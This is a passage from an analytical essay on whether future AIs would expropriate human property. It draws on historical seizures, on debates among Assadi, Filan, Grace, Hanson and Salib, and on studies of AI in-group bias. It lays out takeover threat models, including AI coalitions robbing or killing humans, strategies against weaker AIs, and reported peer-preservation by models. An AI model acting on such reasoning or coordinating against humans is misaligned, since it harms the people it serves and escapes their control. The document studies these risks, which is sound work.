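The seizures spread in two ways. First, governments retaliated when other governments attacked their citizens' property. Powerless humans couldn't retaliate, so this danger would not deter AIs. Second, governments began to treat more people as enemies. In 1915, the Russian government passed laws against enemy landowners that also covered many ethnic German farmers who were the tsar's own subjects. Within three years, the Bolsheviks had abolished private ownership of land, though they had their own reasons and didn't need the tsar's example.

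In the United States, the seizure of German property during the First World War had much less effect on other owners. Most American owners went on as before, the stock market boomed in the 1920s, and Americans lent large sums to Germany. In 1928, Congress agreed to return most of the seized property. Investors could reasonably treat the seizure as a wartime measure that would end with the war. AIs might find it harder to see a seizure of human property as an emergency measure, since there would be no war and no peace settlement to end it.

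### Russia's frozen reserves

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia still legally owns the money but can't use it, so the freeze isn't an expropriation. Around €210 billion of the reserves was in the European Union, most of it at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments.

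Many officials warned that taking Russia's frozen assets outright would set a dangerous precedent. Other governments might decide that their reserves were unsafe in Europe and sell their euros. The European Central Bank worried about trust in the currency, and Belgium feared that it would have to repay Russia if a court ruled against the seizure. In 2024, the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion, to be repaid from the profits on the frozen assets. In December 2025, EU leaders made the freeze indefinite, but decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on the markets instead of using the assets to back a loan.

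A rough calculation shows why they were cautious. At an interest rate of 3 percent, €210 billion yields about €6 billion a year. Euro area governments owe more than €13 trillion, so if a seizure raised the interest rate they paid by just 0.05 percentage points, the extra interest would eventually cancel that income. These governments held the property of a state they strongly disapproved of, yet they still treated the reaction of other owners as a serious risk. This case is the best evidence here that fear of precedent can restrain people who have the power to take something.

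The freeze did not cause a rush out of the euro. According to the International Monetary Fund, the euro made up about 20 percent of the world's disclosed currency reserves both at the end of 2021 and in late 2025. The dollar's share fell from about 59 to 57 percent, but it had been falling slowly since around 2000. The clearest change was in gold, which a central bank can keep at home. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes in each of the three years from 2022 to 2024, about twice their average for the previous decade. High inflation and political tension also made gold attractive, so the freeze doesn't explain all of these purchases.

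Reserve managers had few other places to put their money, which may be why so many left it where it was. Only a handful of countries have bond markets big enough to absorb hundreds of billions of dollars, and most of them had joined the freeze. AIs might also have few alternatives to a property system whose leaders had seized human property. That would limit how much they could punish those leaders by leaving.

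Russia also differs from powerless humans in ways that could have made governments more careful about seizing its assets. It has nuclear weapons, it can seize Western companies' property in Russia, and it can sue. On the other hand, Western governments punished Russia for something it had done, so a country that doesn't invade its neighbours may believe it has little to fear. An AI could feel even safer after a seizure aimed at biological humans, because it could never become one.

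### When conquerors left people their property

Assadi argues from other cases that total expropriation is rare even after a conquest, and seldom profitable. The Spanish conquered Mexico with better weapons and many local allies, but the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. In India, the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands and titles throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948, after the British had left. In the interview with Filan, Assadi adds that even the Romans, who sometimes enslaved whole populations, did not take most of the land in Gaul.

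These people kept their property because they were useful to the conquerors, like the Chinese farmers whom the Mongols decided to tax. Assadi says Spain ennobled the Aztec royals to make the country easier to run, since everyone already agreed on who was king. The Nizams of Hyderabad governed millions of people whom the British would otherwise have had to govern. AIs might need human leaders to keep other humans calm, but only while those humans could still cause trouble.

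Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case in which a total expropriation made sense for the conquerors. Rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many tools and skills, though historians dispute how many. British settlers arrived in the early 19th century and took the land for farms and sheep. They killed many of the inhabitants and moved most of the survivors to a settlement on Flinders Island, where many died. Some Tasmanians today descend from Aboriginal women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands.

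Assadi thinks Tasmania was different because the gap in technology was enormous and the two peoples had never shared a legal system. The Tasmanians also had no central authority to negotiate with. But an official named George Augustus Robinson did negotiate with separate bands in the early 1830s. He persuaded most of the remaining people to leave the main island, and nobody with any power held the British to his promises.

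The settlers' needs explain what happened in Tasmania at least as well as the gap in technology does. They wanted grazing land and had convicts to do the work, so they had little use for the inhabitants. In Mexico, India and China, the conquerors wanted taxes or labour, which they could get only from a living population with something to work on. On this reading, whether conquerors let people keep their property depended on whether they needed those people. Humans whose work was worthless but whose land was valuable would be closer to the Tasmanians than to the rulers of Hyderabad.

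Assadi puts a lot of weight on a shared legal system, which would be the main difference. But a shared legal system didn't protect Uganda's Asians or Zimbabwe's white farmers, who had deeds, bank accounts and lawyers in the same system as everyone else. Assadi could reply that both seizures were economically foolish and more rational agents would have avoided them. But much of the economic damage came from losing people who knew how to run farms and businesses, and AIs wouldn't face that damage.

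The Cherokees' case is harder for either side to use as evidence. By the 1820s they had taken up modern farming and set up a government modelled on that of the United States, which had signed treaties recognising their land. White settlers moved in anyway. President Andrew Jackson sided with the settlers, and the federal government forced the Cherokees to move west in the 1830s. Assadi argues that this was irrational even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes learned that the United States didn't keep its promises. They became less willing to negotiate, and the wars that followed were longer and more expensive.

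If Assadi is right about this effect, the precedent mattered, but mostly to people in the same outgroup. Other Native Americans had good reason to expect the same treatment. The government kept giving white farmers secure titles, often to land it had taken from tribes, and they had no such reason to worry. For AIs, the equivalent would be a seizure from some humans that made all the others fight harder. AIs would avoid even that resistance if they could take everything at once from people who couldn't fight.

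Filan also takes the story as a warning that property rights are hard to restore once someone has broken them. Even if no AI had a good reason to rob humans, each might have a 0.5 percent chance of trying. With 200 AIs acting independently, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one would try, and after that the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, but thinks AIs might police each other to protect the system, as the United States should have policed the settlers. Filan points out that the United States would have had a hard time policing its own president.

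Filan objects more broadly that countries often take only part of what another people owns. Assadi accepts this and expects future wars and revolutions in which some owners lose their property, but sees that as very different from AIs killing or robbing everyone.

A group can lose nearly everything through a series of partial seizures. Tribes in the United States still held about 138 million acres in 1887, after losing most of the continent. That year, Congress began to divide their reservations into plots for families and open the "surplus" to settlers. By 1934, the tribes had about 48 million acres left. At each stage, someone could have pointed out that they still owned a great deal of land.

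## Is "biological human" a clear enough line to stop at?

Congress could keep opening reservations to settlers, but a seizure from "all biological humans" would end when humans had nothing left. If AIs trusted that it would stop there, they could rob humans without fearing for their own property. The risk to AIs therefore depends heavily on how clear the line around "biological human" is.

Katja Grace defends the precedent argument but grants that a clear line would endanger humans in two ways. It would make a seizure easier to organise, because each member of the stronger side would already expect the rest to join in, without anyone having to send an incriminating message. The attackers could also credibly stop at that line, because anyone plotting a later seizure couldn't count on the same support without an equally obvious division among the AIs.

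Grace concludes that humans would be safer among a vast range of robots and human-robot mixtures, with enough trade and friendship between them that nobody could be sure who would side with whom. The most dangerous arrangement would divide humans and robots from the start, with different laws for each or entirely separate systems.

A blurred line would also give some AIs a direct reason to object, because they might be treated as human and lose their own property. If humans own 5 percent of all wealth, an AI that sees a 6 percent chance of the coalition treating it as human should oppose the seizure, because its added risk exceeds the human share. An AI that nobody could mistake for a human doesn't have this reason to object. Blurring the line therefore helps humans only if it puts powerful AIs, or their property, in doubt.

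### Other lines that AIs could draw

Assadi considers three replacements for the existing property system. AIs might reserve property for AIs, for agents with superhuman skill at coordinating, or for a single superintelligence, which would have no other owners to alarm. They might also draw the line between useful and useless agents, or between one developer's models and everyone else's.

| Who keeps property | How others could check | Who is close to the line |
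|---|---|---|
| AIs | Whether the owner has a living body | Uploaded people, people with implants |
| Strong coordinators | Tests and past performance | Middling AIs, large human organisations |
| Useful agents | Whether anyone pays for their work | Older AIs |
| One developer's models | Where the model came from | Modified copies, models trained on another model's output |

Skill at coordinating comes in degrees, so a coalition could keep raising the standard. Assadi thinks a line based on this skill would be hard to use if there were many kinds of AIs with different levels of it. Usefulness has a similar problem, because an AI that is useful now may not be later. The developer's name is a clearer line, but it would split the AIs into groups that could fight each other.

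Greed alone doesn't give AIs a reason to rob only humans, because some AIs might gain more by robbing other AIs too, even if the fight destroyed some wealth. Suppose humans own 10 units of wealth, and models from three developers, X, Y and Z, own 40, 30 and 20. If all the AIs rob the humans, each AI becomes 11 percent richer. If X's and Y's models rob both the humans and Z's models, they become 43 percent richer. They would gain more this way than by joining all the AIs in robbing only the humans, unless the fighting destroyed more than about 22 units, which is slightly more than everything Z's models own.

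Assadi asks why the world should split into humans and AIs rather than into rival alliances that each contain both. Once humans are fully obsolete, the rivals might all be AIs. Most possible divisions of the world, including most natural ones, never lead to war, and wars seldom aim at extermination. Assadi also sees no sign that AIs have an alien culture, and finds most frontier models much closer to Assadi in values than the average person is.

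Mixed alliances are promising for humans who still have something to offer. An alliance of AIs might even protect the humans whose land and companies it relied on, to keep a rival from taking those assets. But most groups that live in peace can hurt each other or gain from trade, so their record is weak evidence of how a group that can do neither would be treated. The outgroup reply also concerns AIs that don't care about humans, so it could hold even if today's models are agreeable.

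The case for drawing the line at biology is that every agent would know which side it was on, and would know that all the others knew too. Humans breathe, eat and sleep, and they think slowly. Neither side could easily switch. To sort AIs by skill or origin, someone would have to run tests and settle disputes about the results. A coalition looking for a focal point would probably notice the difference between humans and AIs first.

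But property is harder to sort than people. A share register contains names and account numbers, and much of what humans own is held through funds, companies and trusts. To take everything humans own, AIs would have to trace each holding back to a living person.

### Owners who are hard to classify

Uploaded people are the most obvious difficulty. Filan would count a digital copy of a human mind as human. Assadi replies that such a copy should have many of an AI's advantages, so upgrades might keep it useful. Filan is less sure, because evolution didn't design the human brain to be upgraded, whereas engineers could design AIs that way.

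If AIs spared uploads, any human who could afford a scan could keep their property by becoming one. If AIs robbed uploads too, the line would no longer be biological, and they would have to check every mind's history. An AI that began as a copy of a person and had since rebuilt itself many times might then worry about whether it counted as human.

Implants raise a similar problem. Suppose the coalition takes property from everyone who does more than half their thinking with a living brain. It would first have to measure that share, and a later coalition could lower the threshold to a quarter, much as Peru's government changed its limit on hectares.

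But AIs could avoid most of these arguments by exempting all the doubtful cases. If humans own 10 units and doubtful cases own 1 of them, the AIs could take the other 9 and frighten hardly anyone. A few people with implants wouldn't protect everyone else. They would matter more if they were very rich, or if so many people could get implants that the exemption covered most of what the AIs hoped to take.

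Governments have also settled hard cases by decree. In 1804, Haiti's new ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the French who remained there. The constitution of 1805 barred white people from owning property but exempted certain groups, including Germans and Poles, some of whom had deserted the French army. It also declared that all Haitians would be known as black. Everyone could see skin colour, but the government still made exceptions for the white people it wanted to keep. AIs could likewise exempt uploads and a few well-connected humans, who would then have less reason to defend the rest.

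Trusts would hide human wealth behind AI names. Suppose an AI trustee holds 100 units for a human family and earns a fee of 0.5 units a year. The register shows the AI as the legal owner, so a coalition would need the trust's documents or the trustee's help to find the humans. If the coalition offered the trustee even a tenth of the property, the trustee would gain 10 units, or 20 years of fees. Such a deal would alarm other AIs mainly if they used trustees themselves, for example to look after their property during a long shutdown.

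Debts between humans and AIs would give AIs conflicting interests in a seizure. Suppose an AI has lent 60 units to a human whose house is worth 100. If the coalition takes the house and repays the loan, it gains 40 units and the lender loses nothing. If it doesn't repay the loan, it gains 100, but 60 of that comes from the AI lender. A seizure is more attractive to AIs that owe money to humans, since an AI company that owes 50 units to human bondholders becomes 50 units richer if the coalition cancels the bonds.

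### What happens if AIs cancel one company's human shares?

Suppose a company has data centres worth 1,000 units and owes AI lenders 400. The remaining 600 units belong to its shareholders, who hold 600 shares worth 1 unit each. Humans hold 240 of these shares, one large AI holds 190, and many smaller AIs hold the other 170.

A coalition now cancels the human shares. The data centres keep running and the company still owes 400 units, so the same 600 units of value are divided among 360 shares. Each share rises from 1 unit to about 1.67, and the AI shareholders gain 240 units in total. The company's lenders are as safe as before. At this stage, AIs that own a company together with humans gain from the humans' loss rather than sharing it.

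The smaller AIs have also lost some allies. The large AI used to have 32 percent of the votes, so the smaller AIs and the humans together could outvote it. Now it has 53 percent and controls the company. It could, for example, make the company sell it computing power at a low price. The smaller AIs have gained about 113 units on paper, but how much of that they receive now depends on the large AI.

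Some AIs also had claims on the cancelled shares. Suppose the human owners had pledged 100 of their 240 shares as security for loans of 60 units from AIs, and another 40 shares belonged to a fund whose investors were half human and half AI. The cancellation costs the AI lenders 60 units, since the humans have nothing left to repay them with, and it costs the fund's AI investors 20. A third of the 240 units the AI shareholders gained therefore came from other AIs. The coalition could make the shareholders pay compensation, which would still leave them with 160 units, but everyone would first have to agree on who was owed what.

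Recent sales would cause further disputes, because humans who saw the seizure coming would try to sell. An AI might have bought 30 of their shares at half price the week before. If the coalition let the sale stand, the humans would keep the 15 units they received. If it cancelled those shares too, the buyer would lose its 15 units, and every AI that had bought property from a human would want to know how far back the cancellations would go.

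Finally, the company has to borrow again. Its lenders have just seen some shares become worthless while identical shares gained value, because of who held them. If they asked for an extra 3 percentage points of interest on 400 units, the company would pay 12 more units a year. At a 5 percent annual discount rate, that would cancel the shareholders' whole gain of 240. But the extra interest would go to other AIs, so AIs as a group would lose only if expensive credit stopped useful projects. Lenders who were confident that the coalition would never treat an AI as human might not charge more.

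The United States faced a similar problem in 1942, when it seized General Aniline & Film, a chemical company that it believed Germans controlled, although a Swiss firm claimed most of the shares. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that innocent shareholders in the Swiss firm could recover their portion, and the parties didn't settle until 1963. Mixed ownership made the seizure slow and expensive but didn't prevent it, and AIs could probably trace owners much faster than lawyers did in the 1940s. Agreeing on rules for doubtful claims would be harder, since every rule would make some AIs richer and others poorer.

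### One property system or two

Robin Hanson, like Grace, wants to keep the line from becoming important. *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010) replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who expected disaster if powerful AIs had the wrong values. Hanson points out that people already keep the peace with foreigners through trade, contracts, law and treaties. Each side only needs to know what behaviour to expect from the other and to speak a language that someone can translate. Hanson advises humans to live among robots, so that many natural alliances include both, and to settle disputes between the groups through the same institutions that settle disputes within them. He thinks those institutions should treat humans and robots as similarly as possible.

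A later post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, adds strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts. Older generations could then save for their later years and pay younger ones to keep up old loyalties. Hanson thinks if courts had enforced such contracts for long enough, AIs would hesitate to break them for fear that other contracts would break down too.

A reader's comment on that post pointed out a weakness in equal treatment. A hundred trillion AIs might vote to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it rusts metal and feeds fires. They could subsidise oxygen for everyone who already needed it and charge all newcomers the market price. The law wouldn't mention humans, but hardly anyone else would have to pay. AIs that wanted human property might find a general rule like this less alarming than an open seizure, because it wouldn't look like an attack on owners.

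Assadi expects seizure to be more likely if a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs suddenly meets human society, and less likely if many kinds of AIs develop gradually and join organisations that also employ humans. Assadi also wants AIs to have legal rights, because a law that denies rights to all of them gives them an obvious reason to unite. Assadi cites Haiti as one example of a slave revolt that led to indiscriminate massacres of free people.

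Several American states have nevertheless started to write the line into law. Idaho barred AI from legal personhood in 2022, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to recognise AI, land, plants, weather or astronomical objects as legal persons.

As introduced by Representative Thaddeus Claggett in 2025, Ohio House Bill 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient, forbid them to marry or manage companies, and bar them from owning land, financial accounts and intellectual property. It would leave responsibility for any harm with the people and companies behind them.

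Even without such laws, AIs can't securely own anything, because they belong to their developers. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an earlier interview with Filan, Salib says banks probably can't open accounts for AIs.

These rules weaken the precedent argument, because an AI that owns nothing has no property to lose by setting a bad precedent. They also make "human" and "owner" nearly the same category, apart from companies and governments. But legislators have good reasons to stop companies from blaming their software, and the danger would come only if the rules were still in place once AIs had lasting goals and controlled most of the economy. AIs might also find ways around the rules. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law may already allow software to control a company that has no human members.

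Salib and Goldstein propose giving sufficiently capable AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs done to them, as corporations already can. They think protections alone, such as a right not to be arbitrarily switched off, would do much less to prevent conflict. Humans couldn't credibly promise to respect such protections as AIs grew more capable, and each one would benefit AIs only by making humans worse off, whereas trade can benefit both sides.

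Salib explains how a contract makes that trade possible. Suppose a buyer could gain 5 by taking goods without paying. If a court would make the buyer pay, the theft might bring in only 2, less than an honest purchase would. Buyers then have a reason to pay, and hardly anyone has to go to court. Humans and AIs couldn't protect themselves with a single contract not to destroy each other, because no judges would be left after a breach. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on billions of small deals.

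Like Hanson and Assadi, Salib and Goldstein would place humans and AIs under the same private law. But their proposal relies mainly on trade in human labour, which Assadi's argument doesn't need. If that labour became worthless, the shared courts and contracts could remain, but humans would have to rely on the AIs needing those institutions for themselves.

Salib and Goldstein think political rights for AIs are probably unnecessary. Without them, AIs could own property but not vote, which would preserve a visible legal difference between AIs and humans. Humans might want to keep the vote to themselves because they could then block a law against human owners, for as long as AIs obeyed the result. But excluding AIs from voting would also give them a common grievance.

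### Do today's models favour other AIs?

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models already treat AIs as their own side. They gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, pairs of texts about 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. A person had written one text in each pair, and a language model had written the other. The models saw each pair in both orders and chose which item to buy or recommend. The table shows how often human judges and the models chose the item with the AI-written text.

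| Item | GPT-4's text: humans | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: humans | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The models chose AI-written descriptions more often than people did in every case but one. The human comparison is weak because it rests on 13 research assistants, with only six judging each kind of item. Some models also tended to pick whichever text came first, which could hide part of their preference. The models weren't told who had written each text, so they may simply have liked the style. A human seller who used an AI to write the advertisement would have gained the same advantage.

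AI models' taste for AI-written text seems to extend to other models' writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of Laurito and colleagues' trials to see whether models especially liked their own writing. On average, they favoured it by 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The reanalysis would almost certainly have detected an advantage of 5 points. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human judges found unlabelled stories by people and by AIs about equally good, while an AI judge strongly preferred the AI-written ones.

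Hiring experiments suggest that models have a stronger preference for their own work. Xu, Li and Jiang (*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, 2025) tested whether models that screen job applicants favour résumés resembling their own output. An early abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), reports that models preferred their own résumés to those written by humans or other models, with a self-preference of 68 to 88 percent across the main models tested.

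Models react differently when a label tells them who the author is. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to mark the same texts out of 10 under different filenames, such as "from Sergey" or "from ChatGPT". On 90 AI-written texts, all three gave slightly lower marks when the filename named an AI instead of a person, by 0.11 to 0.13 points on average. On four of Popov's own texts, the results were mixed, and Claude marked AI-labelled files a little higher. None of the three consistently favoured its own developer's label on those four. These effects are small and don't suggest that current models side with an author because it is an AI.

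Knowing that they are dealing with humans can make AI agents less likely to favour their own group. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, put 64 AI agents into two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients. The agents favoured their own group when everyone was an AI. This favouritism disappeared when the experimenters told them that the other group was entirely human, but it could return if the agents were unsure whether that was true.

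The advice to blur the line between humans and AIs is weaker if AIs have learned to treat humans with special care. They need to recognise humans to do so, and a person they mistook for another AI would lose that protection. Blurring the line makes more sense as a defence against AIs that don't care about humans.

Other experiments do find some fellow feeling among AIs. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models went along with a majority 13.3 percent of the time when they knew nothing about its members, and 17.4 percent of the time when it was made up of AIs in tests that contrasted AIs with humans. A majority from the same model family had a similar effect, but it wasn't statistically significant. All the models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* acted to protect other models. The researchers suggested, according to Fortune (2026), that this could reflect a general reluctance to harm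 other agents or something like "AI solidarity". Of the two, only a general reluctance to harm others might also protect humans.

AIs also vary widely in how willing they are to cooperate. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), models played in groups of the same kind, and each could contribute up to 20 tokens. Claude cooperated 100 percent of the time, DeepSeek 64 percent, Grok 16 percent and Qwen never. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, and finds that they play alike when competing but not when cooperating. If later AIs varied as much, they might find it hard to form a single bloc against humans, and equally hard to keep a joint promise to protect humans.

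AIs' treatment of outsiders may depend more on what they have seen others do than on which group they belong to. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) describes agents in two arbitrarily named groups who divided ten points between a member of each. The group names alone produced 6 to 9 points of favouritism. But in all fifteen models, favouritism fell to about zero when the agents had seen a history of equal sharing, and the agents favoured outsiders when they had seen their group do so. AIs that had watched others honour human deeds for decades might keep honouring them too. However, the agents in the basic version of this task kept none of the points themselves, whereas AIs that seized humans' land would keep it.

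## Would AIs protect humans for fear of becoming obsolete themselves?

An AI can be certain that it will never become a biological human, but it can't be certain that someone will always pay for its work, because newer models keep replacing older ones. A replaced AI with savings would own property without doing anything useful, like the humans in this debate. In the interview with Filan, Assadi uses this point against the outgroup reply, arguing that a coalition that may rob humans because they are useless may one day rob today's AIs for the same reason.

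### Humans, then A, then B

Filan doubts that the weakest AIs in Assadi's example, which has three grades from A (the weakest) to C, would have much to fear. As long as the A AIs do something useful, the others gain by keeping them, and the coalition can draw the line between those who contribute a little and those who contribute nothing.

Assadi answers that the A AIs probably won't be useful for ever. Once nobody needs their work, they will be in the position the humans were in, in a society that has already accepted that useless owners can lose everything. Anyone who expects to stop working one day has reason to oppose a rule like "He who does not work, neither shall he eat", which the Bolsheviks wrote into their 1918 constitution.

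The table shows the results of applying such a rule from start to finish. Total wealth stays at 100 units, and whenever a group becomes obsolete, the remaining groups divide its property in proportion to what they already own.

| | Humans | A AIs | B AIs | C AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| After humans become obsolete | 0 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
| After A AIs become obsolete | 0 | 0 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
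| After B AIs become obsolete | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The A AIs gain 1.1 units from robbing humans and later lose 11.1. The B AIs gain twice and then lose 37.5. Only the C AIs, which nobody overtakes in this example, gain overall. If the A and B AIs can foresee this, they should oppose the first seizure. Together they start with 40 units, compared with the C AIs' 50.

Obsolescence does less to deter AIs from seizing human property if it is far off. An AI that might lose everything right after a seizure would accept an added risk of up to the human share of wealth. An AI that might lose its property only when it became obsolete would accept a higher risk, because it would keep its income until then. The next table shows the highest added risk such an AI would accept if humans own 1 percent of all wealth.

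| Years until the AI is obsolete | It values each year's income 5% less than the last | It values each year's income 1% less than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| 100 | no risk is enough | 2.7% |

Fear of becoming obsolete best protects humans when AIs are patient and expect better AIs to replace them soon. An impatient AI that expects to stay useful for a century would join in seizing human property even if it were certain to lose everything once it became obsolete.

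Assadi's reply also assumes that AIs would think humans were robbed for being useless. A coalition could say instead that it robbed them for being biological, which an obsolete AI isn't. In the essay on AI property rights, Assadi responds to such a rule by saying that the world has no particular reason to split along that line, but this response doesn't involve obsolescence.

AIs that feared becoming obsolete could protect each other without including humans, much as a pension fund pays only its members. They might let anyone who had once done useful work keep their savings. That rule would cover a retired human engineer, but not a child born after the last human job had disappeared, whose only wealth would be inherited. Within a few generations, it would protect hardly any humans.

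Still, an A AI might not know why the coalition robbed humans. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the reason was uselessness, and a 50 percent chance that a coalition with this motive would also rob obsolete AIs. Its risk of losing everything is then 10 percent, well above most of the thresholds in the table. However, some of this risk would exist anyway, since a coalition with no respect for useless owners might have robbed old AIs even if it had left humans alone. Only the risk added by the seizure gives the AI a reason to defend humans.

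Fear of being replaced could also make AIs more dangerous. In *On Owning Galaxies*, Simon Lermen (2026) asks readers to imagine being a superintelligence that can either keep the universe or hand it to humans, who might later replace that superintelligence with another. Lermen expects it to keep the universe. Filan similarly says that early AIs might want to kill humans to stop them from building rival AIs with different goals.

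Both scenarios assume that humans still decide which AIs get built. By the time humans are obsolete, AIs will be designing their own successors, and robbing humans won't slow that down. An ageing AI could use the extra property to pay for guards, but if it had helped to establish that useless owners have no rights, younger AIs could take that property from it.

### Could AIs stay useful for ever?

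Engineers might keep upgrading old AIs so that they never fall behind. Assadi asks why they couldn't upgrade humans as well. Filan replies that AIs are much easier to work on, because engineers could design them for it and because their developers can keep records of the training data and settings and look at every artificial neuron. Filan admits, though, that AI research has so far mostly produced bigger and more confusing systems.

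Assadi says upgrading humans wouldn't have to be as cheap as upgrading AIs, because people with a lot of property at stake would pay a great deal for it. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people altered enough to do useful work in the far future would no longer be recognisably human. Assadi isn't convinced, and thinks staying useful sounds more fun than retiring. But upgraded humans, like workers today, would be safe because others wanted their work, whereas the precedent argument is supposed to protect the humans who don't upgrade. If AIs can always be upgraded, they have no reason to see those humans as a warning about their own future.

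AI progress might also stop. Filan can imagine AIs eventually getting as much out of each atom as physics allows, after which nobody could build a better one. Assadi thinks this is far off and that AIs could become obsolete even then, because economies also change for social reasons. Much of the growth of the past century came from changes such as better ways of managing large companies.

Even a change in fashion might make an AI obsolete. When Assadi was 12, children wore Silly Bandz, rubber bands shaped like animals. At other times the craze has been slap bracelets. The AIs that were best at making one might not be best at making the other. This is a weaker threat than being overtaken by a more capable AI, since fashions come back. An AI that expected a few bad years could save for them, and wouldn't think of itself as permanently useless.

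If everyone knew when progress would end, AIs might stop protecting useless owners long before then. Suppose everyone knows that the C AIs will be the last generation. The C AIs have no successors to fear, so they rob all useless owners, no matter how those owners have behaved. The B AIs can predict that they will lose their property whether or not they spare humans and the A AIs, so they may as well rob both while they can. The A AIs can predict this too, so they have no reason to spare humans.

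A little uncertainty about when progress will end is enough to stop working AIs from seizing the property of useless owners. Suppose that working AIs own 90 units and useless owners have 10. If the working AIs take everything, they have 100 units, but they lose it all if a better generation arrives and does the same to them. If they leave the useless owners alone, they keep their 90 units, as long as any later generation follows the same rule. They therefore do better to hold back if they think the chance of a better generation is more than 10 percent.

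AIs might also choose to stop working. Assadi suggests, though the argument doesn't depend on it, that they could want to work for a while and then enjoy their wealth. Even an AI that never became obsolete would then have a reason to protect idle owners. Filan points out that developers would rather build AIs that don't want to retire. Assadi replies that the prospect of retiring rich can make people work harder, as it does for some startup founders. But people mostly retire because they get old and tired, which doesn't have to happen to AIs.

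### What could weaker AIs do to the strongest?

Even if the C AIs were confident that nobody would ever overtake them, Assadi says they would still have to worry about how weaker AIs would react to a seizure. Weaker AIs could go on strike or ask for more money. Even a small pay rise could cancel what the C AIs had gained from humans.

A strike is harder to organise than a pay demand. Suppose the weaker AIs earn 40 units a year and own property worth 400. Refusing to work for a year would cost them 40 units, so it would be worthwhile only if it lowered their risk of losing all their property by at least 10 percentage points. Each of them would also prefer to keep working while the others went on strike.

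AIs don't need to agree with each other to demand higher pay. An AI that thinks it may lose its savings has less reason to earn money that it can't spend straight away, so it will want more pay for the same work. Some AIs might instead work harder to pay for protection.

The C AIs might gain far more by replacing the weaker AIs with copies of themselves than by robbing humans, as Filan suggests. Suppose the weaker AIs' computers cost 10 units a year to run, and copies of the C AIs could do all the same work. The C AIs would then save 30 of the 40 units they now pay in wages. If human property yields 1 unit a year, this is thirty times what they could gain from robbing humans.

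Weaker AIs that were so easy to replace would be in danger whether or not anyone had robbed humans. They would also be poor protectors, because the C AIs could respond to a strike by replacing them. A strike would work only if the C AIs needed the strikers, or at least would lose a lot by fighting them.

Fighting them would be expensive if they could wreck their data centres first. Filan expects owners to protect computers better as the machines become more valuable. Assadi replies that the opposite has happened so far: early computers filled locked rooms, whereas people now often drop their laptops. But people take less care of laptops because they are cheap to replace. Data centres that ran much of the world economy would be more like the early computers.

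Today's models probably couldn't destroy their own hardware, but Assadi points out that millions of AIs with jobs and bank accounts would have a strong reason to learn how, because threatening to do it would give them bargaining power. The threat is believable if the C AIs mean to kill them, since they would then have nothing to lose by carrying it out, but less believable if the C AIs take a third of their property and leave them running. It would therefore deter total expropriation more than partial expropriation.

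Killing the weaker AIs would also be less profitable if some work always suited small models, as Assadi expects. Filan thinks the biggest model is often the best choice because it finishes sooner, but agrees that tiny models have their uses. However, the C AIs might be able to design new small models that would work without pay and never go on strike. Assadi thinks it would be fairly easy today to train a model that willingly handed its wages to its developer.

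### Are humans like pensioners?

Robin Hanson returned to the comparison with retirees in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy run by "ems", or emulated human brains, which Hanson's earlier essay called uploads. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes the passage in a review for Econlib (2016). Hanson admits that people today expect to retire, whereas ems don't expect to become human. But retired ems would be vulnerable in much the same way as humans. Hanson thinks working ems might therefore leave humans alone if they relied on the same legal and financial systems as humans and had many social ties to humans.

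In an online debate about AI and property, one critic gives three reasons why young people don't vote to kill everyone who has retired and share out their property. Young people want to retire someday too, they care about their parents, and they would find it hard to unite against the power that old people have accumulated. The critic thinks only the difficulty of uniting might protect humans from AIs, and AIs much smarter than us would soon overcome it.

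The wish to retire applies to AIs better than the critic allows, since an AI may expect to become useless. But a young person who helps rob the old is attacking a group they will join if they live long enough, while an AI that robs humans is attacking a group that only resembles the one it may join. Even people who expect to grow old don't always protect the elderly. Some nomadic foragers, including the Aché of Paraguay, sometimes abandoned or killed old people who couldn't keep up with the band. Everyone faced the same fate if they lived that long, but caring for those who couldn't walk was a heavy burden.

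Love of parents carries over to ems more easily than to AIs, because an em might remember raising the children who now live off their investments. Assadi expects AIs to be fond of humans at first, but expects their values to drift as they build and copy new generations. Property rights are meant to protect humans after that fondness fades.

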